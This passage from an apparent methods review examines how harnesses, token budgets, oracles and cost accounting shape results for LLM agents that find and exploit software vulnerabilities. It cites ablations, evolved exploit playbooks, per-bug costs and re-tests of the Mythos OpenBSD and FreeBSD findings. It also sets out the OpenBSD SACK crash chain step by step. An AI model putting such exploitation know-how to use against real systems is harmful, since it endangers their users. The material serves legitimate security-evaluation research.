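|---|---|---|---|---|
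| GPT-5.4, functions found (of 64) | 61 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| Opus 4.6, functions found (of 64) | 49 | 62 | 59 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4, cases validated (of 40) | 0 | 22 | 2 | 23 |
| Opus 4.6, cases validated (of 40) | 0 | 26 | 1 | 27 |

In discovery, Codex came close to SLYP without the tools, while Claude Code needed them to do so. With Opus 4.6, the tools added 13 functions in Claude Code but only 5 in SLYP, so an ablation of SLYP alone would have missed more than half of their benefit to a general agent. SLYP's other features, such as its memory files and its checks against stopping early, seem to provide some of the same benefit, since they added 10 functions without the tools but only 2 with them.

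In validation, the tools showed almost no redundancy. They added 26 cases in each harness with Opus 4.6, and 21 in SLYP and 22 in Codex with GPT-5.4.

The general agents scored the two zeros in a default setup that gave them no way to run a test program, so they could not have confirmed a crash however well they reasoned. When Lee and colleagues gave them only the tool that compiles a test program, runs it and reports the result, Codex and Claude Code each validated 13 cases. At least half of the gain therefore came from access to a test machine, which any serious user would provide, and the rest came from the more specialised tools.

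The model also mattered a great deal. With the full set of tools, SLYP validated 5 cases using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 using Opus 4.6. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt a traditional analyser that applies fixed rules without a language model. Its best version found 35 of the 64 functions and raised 216 false alarms, while SLYP with GPT-5.4 raised 2 false alarms.

The discovery scores probably overstate every agent's performance. Each score counts the best of three runs on each component, and the list of 64 functions comes from the tested agents' confirmed findings plus outside reports. A flaw that everyone missed would not be on the list, so SLYP may have missed flaws even though it found all 64. Token use was also unlimited. With GPT-5.4, SLYP used about 3.0 million tokens per component and Codex used 1.1 million, so the extra tokens might explain SLYP's three-function lead.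 They cannot explain its 15-function lead with Opus 4.6, because Claude Code used more tokens than SLYP with that model.

### Helping an agent reach a known bug

Validation also depends on finding an input that reaches the flaw. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help for an LLM agent searching for such an input. Their system, PAGENT, receives a program's source code and the location of a known bug, and must produce an input that triggers the bug.

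Before the agent starts, static analysis (examining code without running it) finds a route from the program's entry point to the bug and the condition that an input must violate. After each failed attempt, dynamic analysis (observing the program as it runs) shows how much of each function the input reached. In one case, the agent saw that only 10% of a function had run and inferred that its input file was failing an early check. This feedback resembles the checker in SWE-Test, which nearly doubled the average pass rate in Claude Code.

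Desai and colleagues tested PAGENT, an agent guided by static and dynamic analysis, on 203 known bugs from ten open-source projects. It triggered 86 of them with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and 130 with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Compared with an agent that had no guidance, adding static analysis raised the number of successes by 132.9% with the older model and 57.7% with the newer one. Removing dynamic analysis from the full system lowered the number by about 25% with the older model and 42% with the newer one.

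These percentages are not directly comparable, because the ones for static analysis start from the bare agent and the ones for dynamic analysis start from the full system. A 25% loss from the full system is the same as a 33% gain over static analysis alone, and a 42% loss is the same as a 72% gain. Working backwards gives these approximate counts:

| Guidance | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
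|---|---|---|
| None | about 28 | about 48 |
| Static analysis only | about 65 | about 75 |
| Static and dynamic analysis | 86 | 130 |

How much static and dynamic analysis each contribute appears to depend on the model, although Desai and colleagues describe the two contributions as almost equal. With the older model, static analysis added about 37 successes and dynamic analysis then added 21. With the newer model, static analysis added about 27 and dynamic analysis then added 55. This may be because a stronger model makes better use of feedback, but the order in which the two analyses are added also affects the split.

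The table also allows a rough comparison of the effects of model and guidance. The newer model adds about 20 successes without guidance and 44 with it, while guidance adds about 58 for the older model and 82 for the newer one. Desai and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the size of the interaction between model and guidance is uncertain, but the nearly threefold increase with guidance for both models is too large to be chance.

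This ablation is more informative than the paper's headline comparison, in which PAGENT with DeepSeek-V3.2 beat a GPT-5 agent by 130 to 56. Those two agents differed in model, harness and the information they were given. The GPT-5 agent received a written description of each bug and a record of the function calls leading up to the crash, while PAGENT received the code location. More than half of the bugs also come from a single project, the GNU binary tools. Because PAGENT starts with the location, none of these results measures localisation, the work of narrowing a codebase down to the code that contains the bug.

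### Letting a model rewrite the harness

The harnesses discussed so far were all designed by hand, but a model can also write them. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, October 2026) describes a search that improves a harness for judging whether a single C or C++ function is vulnerable. The search uses 202 pairs, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its corrected version.

1. A detector agent applies the starting harness, a 151-line Python file, to every function and records its verdicts.
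2. An optimiser agent reads the earlier harnesses, their scores and their right and wrong verdicts, then writes a new harness.
3. The detector applies the new harness. It starts afresh for each function and sees only the harness and that function, never the answers.
4. The system scores the verdicts and adds them to the history.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to 15 rounds, or until several rounds pass without improvement.

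The optimiser and the detector run on the same model, whose weights never change. At the end, the system keeps each harness that no other harness beats on two measures taken together. One is how often the detector gives the right type and location for a bug it has correctly flagged. The other, which guides the search, is pairwise accuracy:

PairAcc(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(vᵢ) = 1 and f(pᵢ) = 0]

Here N is the number of pairs, vᵢ is the vulnerable function in pair i, and pᵢ is the patched one. The detector f returns 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "safe". The bracketed term is 1 if both verdicts are right and 0 otherwise. A detector that flags every function gets 50% ordinary accuracy but 0% pairwise accuracy, and one that tosses a coin for each function gets 25% pairwise accuracy.

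Any search of this kind can overfit by adapting the harnesses to the examples used to score them. Even if the optimiser learns nothing, luck can inflate the best score. If 15 equally good harnesses each had a random error of 3 points in their scores, the best one would typically score about 5 points above its true level. Ceka and colleagues therefore tested the chosen harnesses on 430 new pairs from PrimeVul, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects.

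| Model used in the search | Gain on the search pairs (points) | Gain on unseen pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.8 | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.3 | 8.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.4 | 5.6 |

All four gains remain on the unseen pairs, but three shrink by about half or more. Overfitting is a likely cause, although these pairs also come from a different dataset and may be harder. The figures for them may still be slightly too high, because each comes from the best of up to five harnesses that the search kept per run.

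The harnesses also helped four models that had not been used in the search. Pairwise accuracy rose by 4.7 points with GPT-OSS-120B, 7.9 with GLM-4.7 Flash, 8.4 with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 14.7 with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 used harnesses written with Opus 4.6 and gained more from them than Opus 4.6 did. The gains therefore do not come only from fitting the harnesses to one model.

The improvement was mainly in precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable. Recall (sensitivity) generally fell as precision rose. Ceka and colleagues give full figures for one harness, written with DeepSeek V4 Flash and applied to OpenAI's much older GPT-4o. The counts below are calculated from their rates on the 430 unseen pairs.

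| | Starting harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 247 | 183 |
| Patched functions wrongly flagged | 232 | 142 |
| Pairs with both verdicts right | 71 | 100 |
| Pairs with both verdicts wrong | 56 | 59 |

The improved harness raised 90 fewer false alarms but missed 64 more real bugs. It became somewhat better at telling the two versions apart. When it flagged exactly one function in a pair, it chose the right one 63% of the time, up from 56%. But it judged both functions correctly in 100 of 430 pairs, or 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from coin tosses. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so a researcher using that measure would have rejected the new harness.

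The right measure depends on how the reports are checked. Fewer false alarms may be worth the missed bugs if people must read every report, but the missed bugs matter more if an oracle can test every report with little effort, because false alarms then do little harm. The task is also narrow because the detector has no tools and can't look at the rest of the program, so these results concern the written instructions more than the other components of a full harness.

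The playbook study, in which GPT-5.4's exploits rose from 4 to 23, covered a broader task. Wang and colleagues evolved their playbooks on 813 published vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025 and tested them on 371 from early 2026. In each round, they ran the current playbook and a proposed revision on the same batch of cases, then based the next revision on whichever did better. The final GPT-5.4 playbook was 1,616 lines long.

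They repeated the experiment with GLM-5.1 in OpenCode, and the number of exploits rose from 18 to 31. The number of test vulnerabilities the model correctly identified, with or without a working exploit, rose only from 36 to 42. Much of this playbook's benefit therefore came from helping the model turn the vulnerabilities it found into working exploits, rather than from helping it find more.

The GLM-5.1 playbook also helped weaker models, after some adaptation to each. Qwen3.6-27B went from 9 identified vulnerabilities to 24, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 4 to 17. The GPT-5.4 playbook raised the same two models only to 19 and 7. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction style. The GLM-5.1 playbook spells out what to check and includes instructions to keep going, while the GPT-5.4 playbook leaves more to the agent's judgement. Each playbook came from a single evolution run, so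 another run might have produced a different ranking.

AgentFlow, a system by Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), searches over a larger part of the harness. According to Riegler and colleagues, it represents a team of agents as a graph and repeatedly edits that graph using records of the agents' actions, the code they reached and the memory errors they caused. With an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a production web browser. The vendor confirmed all ten, and two were critical escapes from the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

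The AgentFlow study also compares publicly ranked harnesses on 89 command-line tasks with the model held fixed. Pass rates range from about 20% to 80%. This range overstates the effect of a typical harness change because it compares the best and worst entries, and the gap between them grows as more harnesses enter the ranking.

### Whether the search had a fair baseline

An automatic search for a better harness uses many more model runs than the harness it starts from. To show that the new harness caused a gain, researchers would have to give the old one the same extra resources, for instance by running it several times and combining the results. Ceka and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, which found that apparent gains can disappear on new tasks or come only from the extra computation used in the search.

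None of the three searches has a baseline that settles this:

| Search | Resources it used | Comparison made |
|---|---|---|
| MetaVul | Up to about 6,000 function verdicts per run, plus the optimiser's work | Starting harness against improved harness, one verdict per function |
| Playbooks | Roughly 2,000 trial audits per playbook | One pass with an empty playbook against one with the evolved playbook |
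| AgentFlow's browser search | 192 GPUs for seven days, about 32,000 GPU-hours | Riegler and colleagues report no run of a fixed harness with the same resources |

The figures for MetaVul and the playbooks are estimates based on the number of rounds and the batch size. MetaVul's verdicts would have been enough to run the starting harness seven more times on every unseen function. Repeated runs would reduce random errors, but would not help where the model consistently mistakes the patched version for the vulnerable one.

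For the playbooks, 2,000 audits equal five to six extra passes over the 371 test cases. The empty playbook produced 4 exploits in one pass with GPT-5.4, so extra passes could match the evolved playbook's 23 only if nearly every pass found new vulnerabilities. That seems unlikely, so the harness effect is fairly convincing even though the baseline is missing. However, individual audits may also have become more expensive. Their estimated cost ranged from $0.07 to $13.50 with the empty playbook and from $0.20 to $19.60 with the evolved one.

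Whether a comparison should include the cost of the search depends on how often someone will use the result. Evolving both playbooks cost about $1,400 in subscriptions. A company that audits thousands of repositories can spread that sum over all of them and compare only running costs, but a comparison for a single audit should include the full amount. AgentFlow's ten vulnerabilities show what the whole configuration can find, but measuring how much the search added would require a run of the starting harness on the same GPUs.

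### How a harness can lose bugs

Changes to a harness can also make results worse. Wang and colleagues found that, in roughly 2 to 7% of cases, an agent with an empty playbook found a vulnerability that the same agent missed with an evolved playbook. They suspect that the evolved playbook directed the agent's attention away from simpler bugs. Some of these losses are probably due to ordinary variation between runs.

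Other losses happen no matter how capable the model is. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) catalogues 13 ways ordinary harness code can drop a real bug. Evron examined 12 open-source harnesses, mostly by reading their source code. Where the outcome depended on how a step behaved, he ran that step on a planted example, usually without a model.

Some of the 13 act before the model sees anything. A harness may leave a file out of the scan, wrongly classify a function as unreachable by outside input, or stop at a size or time limit. Others discard a finding the model has already made. A checking step may reject it because the reply was in an unexpected format, or an old record marking the same bug as fixed may override it. A harness may also reuse a saved "clean" result after its rules have changed.

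Most of these steps exist to save money or reduce false alarms, so they make the same trade-off that lowered MetaVul's recall. Here, though, the user often can't notice the missed vulnerabilities, because an empty report looks the same whether the code is safe, the model misjudged it, or the model never received it.

Evron makes no claim about how common these losses are. He helps maintain two of the 12 harnesses and examined those most closely, so the catalogue shows that the problems exist in real tools but not how many bugs they cause the tools to miss. Still, faults in harness code are evidently not rare. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) describes an automatic testing tool that found 122 bugs in general-purpose agent harnesses, 88 of them previously unknown. Seven were in SWE-agent, a harness that researchers often use in experiments like those above. The effect of these bugs on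 benchmark scores is unknown.

A harness that drops real bugs also distorts comparisons between models. If the harness passes a share c of the real bugs to a model, and the model recognises a share s of those, the share that reaches the report is c × s. Suppose one model recognises 50% and another 80%. With a harness that drops nothing, their scores differ by 30 points. With a harness that drops 40% of the bugs, they score 30% and 48%, a difference of 18 points, and even a perfect model could not score above 60%. A team can estimate c for the steps before the model, without running a model, by planting known bugs in many parts of a codebase and counting how many the harness passes on.

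## Comparing systems at equal numbers of attempts and equal cost

A system that finds a bug in one run out of twelve will very probably find it at least once in thirty runs, so a report that it found the bug means little without the number of runs and their total cost. A fair comparison has to give each system the same number of attempts or the same budget, and the result can depend on which of the two is held equal.

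### The chance that at least one run succeeds

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. Making exactly k runs gives a poor estimate, because the result is just a yes or a no. Evaluators can instead make a larger number of runs, n, count the successes, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. The fraction is the share of k-run samples with no successes, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one.

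Suppose 8 runs out of 100 find a bug. Then pass@1 is 1 − 92/100 = 0.08. For k = 10, the fraction subtracted from 1 is about 0.417, so pass@10 is about 0.58.

The formula with combinations is unbiased, because any k of the n runs are a fair sample of what k new runs would do. Putting the measured 8% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives a pass@10 of 57%. This method's estimates are too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Even the unbiased estimate can be imprecise. For 8 successes in 100 runs, the 95% interval for p is about 4% to 15%, which corresponds to a pass@10 from 34% to 80%.

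Evaluators also have to apply the formula to each bug separately and then average the results. A model that finds the same 8 bugs out of 100 on every run, and no others, has an average success rate of 8% too, but ten runs will still find only 8 bugs.

### Why checking is part of the result

A search counts as a success under pass@10 if any of its ten runs found the bug, but someone still has to work out which of the ten reports is right. If they can check only one and pick it at random, their chance of success is 8%, the same as with a single run. Reaching 58% requires an oracle that can test all ten. *AnyPoC* (2026) says that fuzzing can use huge amounts of computation because it has strong oracles, and that human validation is the bottleneck when language models look for bugs.

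The choice of oracle can change a comparison a great deal. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, gave agents 344 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and two browser engines. The agent receives the source code, the type of vulnerability and the type of error to expect, and must write an input that triggers the bug. On the 103 tasks from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, three ways of counting successes gave these results:

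| Rule for counting a success | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The input crashes the vulnerable version | 58 | 42 |
| It also runs cleanly on the patched version | 18 | 17 |
| A model judges whether the crash comes from the target bug | 49 | 23 |

The first rule credits crashes caused by unrelated bugs. The second rejects many valid inputs because the patched version stops with a different, harmless error. The third matched a manual review of the V8 results exactly. The two configurations look equal under the second rule, but GPT-5.5 in Codex solves more than twice as many tasks as the other configuration under the third.

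### When checking reverses the ranking

Suppose a strong model costs $10 per run and finds a bug in 8% of runs, while a cheap model costs $1 per run and finds the same bug in 2% of runs. Model spending per success is $10 / 0.08 = $125 for the strong model and $1 / 0.02 = $50 for the cheap one.

Suppose every run also produces a report that costs $20 to check. The strong model needs an average of 12.5 runs per success at $30 each, or $375. The cheap model needs 50 runs at $21 each, or $1,050. The ranking reverses once checking costs more than $2 per report.

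The same two models can be compared by their chance of finding the bug at least once:

| What both searches get | Strong model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs | 57% | 18% |
| $100 for the model, with free checking | 57% (10 runs) | 87% (100 runs) |
| $300 for the model and checking together | 57% (10 runs) | 25% (14 runs) |

The example assumes that the cheap model has some chance of finding the bug on every run. If the model can't find the bug, the extra runs only add more reports to check.

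### The thousand runs on OpenBSD

The best-known cost figures come from Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness in which Claude Code runs in an isolated container with the source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. Each agent starts from a different file, and the files the model rates most likely to contain bugs come first.

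About a thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over the network, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

Nobody could have bought only the successful $50 run, because nobody knew beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed. At $20 per run, $50 pays for two or three. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, two or three runs have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. Carlini and colleagues do not report how many runs found it. A run that starts from the right file may have a much better chance, but then most of the $20,000 was spent on localisation, and the $50 figure excludes that cost.

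The total is more useful when divided by the number of findings. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48 and get an upper limit of $417 to $833 per finding. That covers only the runs, not the security professionals Anthropic pays to validate reports before it sends them to maintainers. Some of the findings may also be minor.

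*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) reports reproducing the OpenBSD flaw for even less, $0.46. In its system, language models write pattern detectors based on past vulnerabilities, then try to prove that each match is exploitable. The $0.46 figure has the same problem, because the flaw was already public and someone who didn't know about it would have had to pay for a scan of OpenBSD. The scan that the paper compares with Anthropic's cost $612 and flagged 4,118 candidates. That $612 is a fairer figure to compare with Anthropic's $20,000, although the two searches produced different findings and nobody has compared their severity.

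### Published costs per bug

Several other studies publish enough data to calculate a cost per success. Shakevsky and colleagues scanned 50 projects for $2,828. From 17,574 candidates, their system produced 510 proofs of exploitability that passed its automatic checks, and 12 findings have received CVE IDs so far. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) puts the cost of an OpenAI search of the Linux kernel at about $1.2 million in model credits for 948 privilege-escalation bugs, which let a user gain rights they should not have. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a much lower cost of five cents per valid exploit.

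| Search | What counts as a success | Spending per success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's search of Linux | Privilege-escalation bug | about $1,270 |
| Antiproof, 50 projects | CVE ID received so far | $236 |
| SEC-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Known bug triggered | $71.58 |
| SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 in Codex | Known bug triggered | $19.23 |
| Antiproof, 50 projects | Exploit proof accepted by the system | $5.55 |
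| Node.js packages | Valid exploit | $0.05 |

This range is weak evidence of which system is best, because the targets and definitions of success differ so much. The Node.js study spent $0.089 per package and $0.050 per valid exploit, which implies nearly two exploits per package. A search of ordinary packages would also include the cost of checking many that contain no flaw. Antiproof's cost per accepted proof varies several hundredfold between targets, from $0.36 in Ray, a system for training and running AI models, to $315 in Fluent Bit, a log-processing program where only one proof was accepted.

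Antiproof's two rows come from the same scan. Its developers selected 100 of the 510 proofs for manual review and disclosure, so the cost per CVE ID should fall as they review and disclose the rest. Neither figure includes the cost of building the detectors.

These figures leave out people's time, so none of them is a full cost per confirmed bug. For illustration, Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert takes half an hour to two hours to check a report, at $100 to $250 an hour, or $50 to $500 per report. At those rates, reviewing Antiproof's 100 selected findings would cost $5,000 to $50,000, more than the scan itself.

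A "confirmed" finding can also mean either a bug or a vulnerability. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Carlini and colleagues say all 112 were real bugs, but Pesoli and colleagues count only 22 vulnerabilities among them, so the cost per vulnerability was about five times the cost per bug. They recommend that developers publish the number of raw candidates, submitted reports and accepted findings, as well as the hours spent on validation, the cost of failed runs and the engineering work that went into the harness.

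Changing the harness can also change the cost. *OpenAnt* (2026) reports a total cost of $1,461 for analysing eight projects with a harness that first discards functions an attacker can't reach. Analysing every function would have cost an estimated $23,700. The saving is only worthwhile if the filter keeps the functions with real bugs, and Evron's catalogue includes harnesses that wrongly classify functions as unreachable.

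### How success grows with the token budget

The amount spent on each run matters as well as the number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the AI security company Irregular on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of private cyber tasks. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10.

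The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. The next 5 points would therefore take another 50 million tokens per attempt. Cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more runs get far enough to succeed, then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

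AISI could not determine precisely how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the model. Its agents could keep working for that long only with a tool that compressed their history. But newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of harness, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends partly on the model.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the agent must obtain a hidden piece of text (the flag). All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the paper counted a gain of as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement, so some of the curves could be nearly flat. The agents were also told whether each answer was correct, which is easy to check against a flag. Real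 code has no flag to check against, and searching it for longer may also produce more false reports.

The token budget affects estimates of how difficult a task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures difficulty by the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 to 14 hours.

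Larger budgets don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that much larger budgets made a negligible difference for one model on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested larger budgets on business-logic flaws, where a program runs normally but allows something it should forbid. Only 8 of 160 scheduled attempts succeeded, and seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. Three of the eight successes came after the attempt had exceeded the study's usual limits of $5 and 20 minutes. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, which is harder with flaws that cause no crash.

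A fixed number of tokens can also go to one long run or several short ones. On TerminalBench, a set of general command-line tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten runs of 1 million tokens succeeded at least once 72.0% of the time, against 65.7% for a single run of 10 million. Below a total of about 5 million tokens, the single run did better. So even when two systems get the same number of tokens, the way those tokens are divided into runs can suit one system better than the other.

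### How a cap can mislead

SEC-bench Pro gave every agent 90 minutes per task, which made Opus 4.6 in Claude Code look weak. It solved 22.3% of the V8 tasks, but 67 of its 103 runs reached the time limit. Among the runs that finished, it solved 61.1%, compared with 48.0% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. It would not necessarily reach 61.1% with more time, because runs on easier tasks are more likely to finish. Its score could be anywhere from 22%, if extra time helped none of the unfinished runs, to 86%, if all of them succeeded.

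The time limit also helped Opus 4.6 by letting it spend more money. The costs per solved task imply total spending over all 344 tasks of about $7,600 for Opus 4.6 and $3,900 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 had spent almost twice as much when it ran out of time, so a comparison at equal cost would have favoured GPT-5.5 even more.

Unequal budgets can also make a harness look strong. *EvoMAS* (2026) describes a system that evolves teams of agents and tests it on general coding tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system solved 42.7% of tasks using 29 million tokens, while one run of an ordinary agent solved 33.6% using 2.3 million. Ten runs of the ordinary agent, with a model choosing the best answer, solved 37.8% using 40 million tokens, which reduced the gap from 9.1 points to 4.9. Running the ordinary agent more often therefore closed nearly half of the apparent harness effect. The rest remained even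 though the ordinary agent used more tokens than the system. The MetaVul and playbook studies lacked this kind of baseline.

The harness that solves more tasks can also cost less. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compares three harnesses running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same ten vulnerability-discovery tasks. OpenCode solved all ten for $8.58, while EnIGMA and the Cybench agent solved five each, for $21.06 and $49.34. Including failed runs, each success cost $0.86 with OpenCode, $4.21 with EnIGMA and $9.87 with the Cybench agent. EnIGMA and the Cybench agent cut off old history when it gets too long, which may have made the model repeat work, but the experiment does not isolate the cause of the difference.

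Cost per success can mislead too. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran several models on Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved task, but only because it refused 106 of 117 attempts, and refusals cost almost nothing. It solved 9.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%.

The dollar figures in that study also need adjusting before comparison with others. Kassianik and colleagues ran each of the 39 tasks three times, and their figures appear to divide the cost of all three passes by the number of tasks solved in an average pass. Claude Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 is more than 39 attempts at $2.10 could cost, which suggests that it covers more than one pass. Dividing by all the successful runs instead gives $0.39 per success for GPT-5.5, compared with the reported $1.16. This adjustment does not change the ranking of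 the models.

### Choosing what to hold equal

Each way of matching two systems answers a different practical question:

| Held equal | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Which system is more likely to succeed in one run? | One run may cost many times more than another |
| Tokens | Which harness makes better use of the same model? | Token prices and counting methods differ |
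| Dollars | Which system finds more for a given budget at today's prices? | Prices change, and the bill may omit labour |
| Wall-clock time | Which system finds more before a deadline? | One system may run more agents at once or use faster servers |
| Human checking hours | Which system gives a fixed team more confirmed bugs? | The answer depends on the team's skill and tools |

Tokens are a reasonable unit for comparing harnesses with the same model if the harnesses count them the same way. The 40-fold difference between OpenCode and Goose may be partly due to different counting methods. Dollars are usually better for comparing models, because a token from a large model can cost many times more than one from a small model. Inconsistent accounting can distort dollar comparisons too, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) corrected such distortions by recalculating the costs in 58,197 records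 of agent runs with one standard method.

The time spent checking reports matters most when reports are often wrong. In *PROBE* (2026), agents looked for bugs that maintainers had already fixed. As spending rose from $8 to $131, the share of those bugs they found rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Precision stayed about the same, so finding three times as many bugs would also mean reading about three times as many reports. No run had a precision above 8.1%, so a reviewer would read at least 12 reports for each one that matched a known fix. Some of the others may describe real bugs that nobody has fixed yet, but the reviewer would still have to read them to find out.

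Whether to compare systems at equal attempts or equal cost therefore depends on who is searching. In the earlier example, a volunteer maintainer who can check 20 reports has an 81% chance of finding the bug with the strong model and 33% with the cheap one. An attacker who has $200 and can confirm an exploit by running it has an 81% chance with the strong model and 98% with the cheap one.

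## Re-finding famous bugs with other models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of these, so outsiders could examine only a handful. Within days, security companies were testing cheaper models on that handful to see whether finding the bugs required Mythos.

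Most of these tests differ from Anthropic's search in the harness, the amount of code and the hints supplied, as well as in the model. None includes Mythos Preview, so they can't measure how much it adds over another model in the same harness. They do show how far other models get with a given amount of help.

### Two bugs of unequal difficulty

The first bug had been in FreeBSD's network file server for 17 years. When a client identifies itself, a kernel function copies the client's credentials into a 128-byte block of memory. Other fields fill 32 of those bytes, leaving 96, but an earlier check lets through credentials of up to 400 bytes. An attacker can therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end of the block and take over the machine. Carlini and colleagues call this flaw relatively straightforward.

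The second is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that turned up in Anthropic's thousand-run search. It is in the code for selective acknowledgement (SACK), which lets one computer tell another which ranges of bytes have arrived. The kernel keeps a list of the gaps between those ranges. Causing a crash takes three steps:

1. The code checks the end of a reported range but not its start, so an attacker can choose any start.
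2. The code compares two 32-bit sequence numbers by subtracting them and looking at the sign, which gives the wrong answer when they are about 2³¹ apart. A well-chosen start therefore seems to lie both below the gap and above the highest byte acknowledged so far.
3. The kernel deletes the only gap in the list, then tries to attach a new gap to the one it has just deleted. It writes through an empty pointer and crashes.

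The missing check is normally harmless and the third step is normally unreachable, so a reviewer has to see how all three fit together.

### One function and one question

The best-known test came from AISLE, a company that runs an AI system for finding and patching vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models the vulnerable FreeBSD function and telling them that it handles credentials from the network and that the sender controls their length. Each model got one call and no tools. All eight found the overflow, including one that has 3.6 billion active parameters and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

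One of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the full chain in the OpenBSD function, and Kimi K2 got part of it. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but rated the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort had also hinted that the models should consider wraparound, the problem in the second step.

Fort concludes that the lasting advantage in this field lies in the system around the model, and that models' abilities are "jagged", meaning that the best model on one task can fail at another. The models received the right function and often a hint, so he treats their scores as an upper bound on what they would achieve in an autonomous scan. He doesn't claim that they could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw from start to finish, or that Mythos is weak. AISLE has a commercial interest in his conclusion because it builds the kind of system he says matters most.

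### Giving the model a whole file

To report a bug, a search has to reach the right code, recognise the flaw and keep the finding through triage, the checking that separates real reports from false ones:

P(reported) = P(reached) × P(recognised, if reached) × P(kept, if recognised)

Fort's test fixed the first probability at 1 and left out the third.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code-scanning company Semgrep, tested five models with less help. Semgrep gave each model the whole file containing each bug and a plain request to find the vulnerability, and ran it eight times on each file. None of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD file described the full chain. Only two of the 40 runs on the FreeBSD file, both with GPT-5.4, reported the right function as the main finding. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of its eight runs, but reported a different bug first.

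Semgrep then supplied only the vulnerable function. On FreeBSD, the three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google identified the overflow in all 24 runs, which agrees with Fort's result. On OpenBSD, more than half of the 40 runs found both the missing check and the empty pointer, but only four found the wraparound. Fort's hint pointed to the wraparound, so the hint probably helped, although most of his models failed even with it.

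Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a third arrangement. The model first reads the file and plans how to divide it, and then a separate agent reviews each piece and can consult the rest of the codebase. The FreeBSD file became 42 pieces, with the vulnerable function in the thirtieth. Two models appear in both companies' tests:

| Harness and code supplied | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 |
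|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, function only | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
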